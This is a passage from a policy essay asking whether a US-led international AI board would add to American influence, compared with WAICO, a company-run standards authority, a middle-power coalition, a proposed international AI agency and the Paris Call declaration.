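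However, there are only three cases, and the American objections were only partly about design. No membership rule would satisfy a government that thinks the UN should stay out of AI. But the complaints about authoritarian influence and secretive selection reflect a fear that someone else will dominate. A cap on members would restrain China as well as the United States, and a clearer selection process would address the complaint about secrecy. The United States let the panel's founding rules pass without a vote and objected six months later to its members and mandate, which suggests that the cap was not the main problem.

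Some people might still prefer a steered board to an independent one because it could publish more evidence, but the results it withholds could mislead people. Suppose American companies release eight new models in a year. With Washington's cooperation, a steered board tests all eight but publishes only six results, because officials have classified the two worst. An independent board gets access to three models and publishes everything it finds. The steered board has published twice as many results, but a Brazilian regulator may take the two missing results as a good sign, whereas nobody would think the independent board had cleared the five models it never tested.

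A board steered by one government would do less harm if it had to publish a list of every model it had asked to test, every refusal and every result it was withholding. The list could omit dangerous details and still let a regulator in Brazil, for example, know which models to worry about.

A board that is independent of governments can also lose the support of weaker states. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that this bloc wanted governments to help guide the panel and have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The developing countries had a reasonable argument, because ministers are more likely to act on a report if they helped to choose its questions. The IPCC gives governments this role, but its assessments take six to seven years, and an AI board that slow would be describing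 models no longer in use.

Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two separate reports, a broad one that governments would help to write through the UN and an annual one on advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists. The UN then set up a panel of independent scientists, much like the arrangement they had warned might lack political legitimacy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed combining a council of 40 states with a committee of experts. A board could divide work in a similar way, with governments choosing the questions and experts answering them. This would give the United States a reason to take part, but a government that chooses the questions can leave out those about a friendly company's model, so the experts would need the right to add their own questions.

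Rules that don't require a government to give anything up seem easy for it to accept. Published dissents may even encourage a powerful state to join, since it can object in public without blocking a report or leaving. Fixed terms, shared chairs and having members serve in a personal capacity also require little of it. A funding cap would reduce the American bill, although the other members would have to make up the difference. A strong state would lose little from a cap on members if the board is an advisory panel, but more if the board votes.

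Repeated testing poses little security risk for open-weight models, but for unreleased ones, each extra institute is another place from which secrets could leak. The right to see raw evidence would do the most to limit selective release, but it probably also carries the greatest security risk. As a compromise, a few security-cleared testers from different countries could read the records in a secure room and publish only whether the official summary was fair. This is a much smaller request, though Washington could still refuse it.

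The founders could start with the rules that are easier to accept and add the harder ones later, once governments had some experience of the board. But under a consensus rule, the dominant government could block every addition. A review date in the founding text would force the members to discuss new rules, but it could also give opponents a chance to weaken the board. In the session that begins in September 2027, the UN General Assembly may decide whether and how its own panel continues, well before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

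## Where power over AI goes if there is no board

A poorly designed board could still be better than none. Even if the United States dominated the board, American officials might gain little influence beyond what they already have. Premise 5 of the objection, that a board would add to the dominant government's influence, could therefore be false.

Whether a board would hand power to the government that dominates it depends on what would happen without the board. A board with a dominant member would be a step backwards if every government would otherwise have an equal say over AI, but nobody is proposing that. The fair comparison is with arrangements that exist or that someone is trying to build. For each, it helps to ask who decides, whom the decision binds, and who can object and expect an answer.

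Suppose an American company finishes a frontier model that is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. Kenyan hospitals want to use it to check their systems, while American officials worry about hackers using it. Kenya is a useful example because it takes part in so many international efforts. It was a guest at the G7 summit in Évian and belongs to the international network of testing institutes. In 2026 it signed the September call for control of frontier models and the treaty founding a Chinese-led AI organisation.

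### The home government decides

Without a new institution, the US government would decide who can use an AI model, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Such an order binds only the company, but hospitals in Nairobi that use the model would lose access to it. The company could sue in an American court, while Kenya could complain through its embassy but would have no right to a reply.

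The government can also judge models and pressure developers itself. In May its testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 June Donald Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

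The United States can also win foreign support without a board. On 25 and 26 June, while foreigners were still cut off from Anthropic's two models, ten new partners joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains. They included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and Kazakhstan, and brought the total to 24. At the same meeting, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, and some governments probably joined because they wanted chips, but the order against Anthropic evidently didn't deter the new partners.

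Premise 5 is hardest to defend in this case, because a government that can switch off a model worldwide and recruit ten partners two weeks later without a board has less to gain from one than the objection suggests.

### Rival blocs

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters there, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, and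 China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed two more.

The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), who has gone through the agreement article by article, explains that WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help members build expertise, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the listed functions would let it inspect a developer or impose a fine. Any state can apply to join, subject to the council's approval, and a member can leave after a year's notice.

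All WAICO members sit on its council, which needs two-thirds of them present to decide anything. The council seeks consensus first, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 votes could then decide a question. China appears to have no veto, so it has less formal power in WAICO than any member has in the FSB.

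China still has informal influence over WAICO, since it proposed the organisation, hosts it and has the most AI expertise to share. Member states will pay contributions on an agreed scale, but WAICO can also take money from companies and individuals if the council approves. A Chinese developer could, for example, pay for a course that teaches foreign officials how to regulate models like its own.

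Experts disagree about how much WAICO adds to China's influence. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová says it mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She expects it to bring China more partners, steadier support at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI, rather than direct control over rules. On her account, China already had most of its influence and WAICO adds a little. Michael Caster of the rights group ARTICLE 19 puts more weight on the rules, because he thinks WAICO could make Chinese approaches seem normal to its members, who could then promote them in more influential bodies. Neither view has much evidence behind it yet, because WAICO has hardly begun work.

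Kenya has a seat in WAICO and may get training and cheap Chinese models through it. But WAICO has no control over the American hospital model, and no American official sits on its council to explain a refusal. If the US government withheld the model, Kenya could use a Chinese one instead. That could bring its own risks. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones.

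A country can join more than one bloc. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, WAICO in July and the September call for control of frontier models. A government that can do this has some bargaining power, because each side has a reason to make it a better offer. It would lose some of that power if one US-led board set the standards that everyone had to meet.

### A standards body run by companies

Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body on 14 July 2026 that AI developers would pay for, Constantin reported. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms pay for and the government oversees. Hassabis had already told the G7 leaders at Évian that such a body should ideally work closely with other democracies.

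By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without the government, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The US government passed up a chance to supervise a body that US companies wanted to fund, which is some evidence against the idea that it takes every opportunity to dominate an institution.

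The new authority would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its founders have not explained how they would enforce any of this, and a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. The original FINRA has strong legal backing. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

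The developers would therefore decide, and they would bind only themselves. A Kenyan hospital that thought the tests ignored its needs could write to the authority, but would have no right to an answer. The arrangement would also do little to reduce American influence, because all three companies are subject to American law and officials could still pressure them. American test methods might also spread to countries whose governments had no chance to argue about them.

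Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to act. He wants governments and civil society to take part, and rules that cover how companies treat competitors and customers as well as how their models work. He also insists on enforcement, which would make the result stronger than an AI stability board.

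### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Britain and Germany, which have considerable wealth and influence but much less than the United States or China. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa where many policy advisers wanted these countries to set limits on AI together. Journalists could quote the advisers but not name them. One said that "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney, acting alone, called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the chips to back up the demand. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

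A coalition's best source of power would be its customers. If the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan all required the same test before a model went on sale, an American developer would probably run the test rather than lose those markets. The coalition's governments would set the rule, which would bind every company that sold there, and those companies could object in the members' courts. Some political support already exists, since the President of Finland and the other leaders behind the September call asked companies for mandatory testing before release.

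But customers give a coalition the power to refuse a model, not to obtain one. The coalition could keep the hospital model out of Europe if European testers thought it dangerous. If the US government withheld the model from foreigners, the coalition could help the Kenyan hospitals only by threatening retaliation or building its own model. Building one would take years and many chips, most of which Americans control.

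Even so, this alternative would reduce American influence the most if it succeeded. Replacing it with a US-led board would be a real gain for the United States, which would make premise 5 much easier to accept.

### An agency open to all states

Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served on a UN advisory body on AI, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in July 2026, four days after Sam Altman called for a US-led forum. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they considered Altman's forum better than leaving every country to improvise, but noted that his article did not mention the UN.

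Their agency would keep a global record of the evidence on AI and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments learn to regulate and give them a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. It would still be a kind of AI stability board, so the choice here is between two boards with different founders, not between a board and no board.

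A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies would start the agency without waiting for a treaty. Chesterman and Hall listed Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries with the interest and ability to build momentum. They thought the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but did not want either to delay the start. The first members would write the rules, so if the United States joined in the fifth year, it would find a voting system and staff it had not chosen.

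An international AI agency might also never be set up. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. An AI agency without the United States would struggle to get evidence about American models. Chesterman and Hall suggested that an agency could give the existing network of testing institutes a global home, but the American institute belongs to that network, so the US government would have a say in the move.

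Kenya was not on the proposal's list of likely founders, although the proposed agency is supposed to represent the whole world. According to the proposal, most states cannot regulate frontier AI in any meaningful way and will import rules from elsewhere "with no voice in their making". A coalition of richer countries could also make rules without the other states for several years, until it admitted them.

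### Declarations without an institution

Governments can also agree only on principles. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration, is the most detailed recent attempt. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's list the next morning also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were on neither list.

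Some of the promises resemble the work of a board. The signatories agreed to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public collection. Developers promised to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training. The text is weaker on serious incidents, because the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

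Each signatory decides what its own promises require. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and nobody else is responsible for judging when it is appropriate. The word "non-sensitive" gives governments and companies similar freedom over what they publish. If a developer broke its promise about the hospital model, Kenya could criticise it in public, but it could have done that without the declaration.

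The Paris Call gives no government a new way to dominate others, but it also doesn't weaken the government that is already dominant. It would not have required American officials to explain their June order to anyone. Its practical value may depend on how others use it, for example by taking up Emmanuel Macron's idea of making market access conditional on following its principles.

### What a US-led board would change

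The table compares these alternatives with a board that only publishes and whose most influential member is the United States.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whom it binds | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government alone | American officials | The developer, and in effect its customers everywhere | The developer, in American courts |
| WAICO | Member states, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | No developer directly | Member states |
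| Company-run body | The founding developers | Developers that choose to join | Probably only the developers that join |
| Middle-power coalition | Member governments | Companies that sell in member countries | Those companies, in members' courts |
| International AI Agency | Its founders, and later all members | Nobody by law | Eventually, any state |
| Paris Call | Each signatory for itself | Nobody by law | Anyone, but with no procedure |
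| US-led board | Its members, with American officials ahead | Nobody by law, though access to models might depend on its standards | Member states |

A US-led board would give its other members a place to object that they would not have if the US government acted alone. Kenya would benefit only if it got a seat, which is doubtful if the board is a forum of leading democracies.

But even with a board, officials in Washington would keep export controls, the testing agreements and their influence over developers, and they could use the board as well. A board would therefore reduce American influence only if membership made those existing powers harder to use. The main disagreement behind premise 5 is whether membership would do so.

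### The case that a board would restrain its strongest member

The US government never had to defend its June order to the people abroad who lost access. On a board, American officials who wanted other countries to adopt a standard would have to give reasons for it. Other members could then hold them to those reasons.

Suppose a board had existed in early 2026 and had adopted an American proposal that governments should restrict a model only if it could do harm that freely available models could not. When the order came, European members could have pointed to Anthropic's conclusion that weaker models, one of them freely available, found the same flaws. American officials could have replied that Anthropic's model was faster or more reliable, and they might have been right. If they had ignored the objection instead, they would have been breaking their own rule in front of governments whose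 companies buy American AI.

This argument holds even if the board is not independent and American officials dominate the drafting, because the rule that embarrasses them is one they wrote themselves. A government that writes rules for others usually has to phrase them in general terms, which also cover its own conduct.

However, the members would need to argue in public, or at least publish their reasons. In a body as private as the Financial Stability Board, officials could give one explanation in the meeting and another to the press. They could also answer any challenge by saying they had classified evidence that the others did not.

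The United States would also have to care enough about a board to take part. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, where all 193 member states had a place, the American speaker was a senior adviser from the White House science office, which Tanner and colleagues describe as working-level participation. A government that sends an adviser at that level is not under much pressure. The United States would take a board more seriously if the board offered something it wanted, such as foreign approval of American standards.

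### The case that a board would lend it legitimacy

That approval also makes a board dangerous. The United States has the models, the chips and the legal power to withhold them. It lacks legitimacy, which is others' willingness to accept its decisions as rightful and follow them without pressure. After the June order, European officials talked about reducing their dependence on American technology. At the Ottawa meeting, a policy advocate said that staff at the leading American AI companies doubted whether their own government was a "reliable, good-faith actor", BetaKit reported.

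If the US government refused Kenya the hospital model on its own authority, Kenya's president could denounce the refusal, ask other countries for support and turn to China. If it refused because Kenya had not met a board's security standard, the refusal would look like Kenya's failure. The president would have to argue with an international body, perhaps one that Kenya belongs to, and other governments would have less reason to take his side. American officials would have the same power over the model in both cases, but with a board they could use it with less political damage.

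Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is a precedent. According to Forethought, the United States could have set up a global communications satellite system by itself in the 1960s, but gave up some control to get the public-relations benefits of an international organisation. It began with 61 per cent of the votes in 1964. It gave up more control once other countries had joined and could bargain over the permanent rules, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent.

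WAICO suggests that a government can gain some of this standing without giving up much. At its launch, António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, Xinhua reported, and Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership. Michael Caster, a CEIAS contributor, worries that Serbia, as a European founding member, has given the organisation early legitimacy. Guterres also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, a warning that applies to China as well. But Chinese state media could quote the more favourable remarks, and China had not given up any control over its own developers in return.

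The two cases are compatible, because a board could give the United States legitimacy while taking away some of its freedom of action, as Intelsat did. Whether premise 5 holds then depends on the board's terms, above all on whether its approval would guarantee access to American models. If it did, or if Washington had to publish its reasons for every refusal, the United States could easily end up with less influence than it has now. Otherwise it would gain legitimacy and give up very little.

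A US-led board could also add to American influence by crowding out rival institutions. Carney is an obvious candidate to lead a coalition of middle powers, yet he reportedly agreed at Évian that the United States could lead an AI coalition. If Canada, Britain and Germany put their best testers and diplomats into an American forum, they would have fewer for an agency like Chesterman and Hall's. That would be a serious loss only if the agency had a real chance of succeeding, which is hard to judge while both it and the American forum are still proposals.
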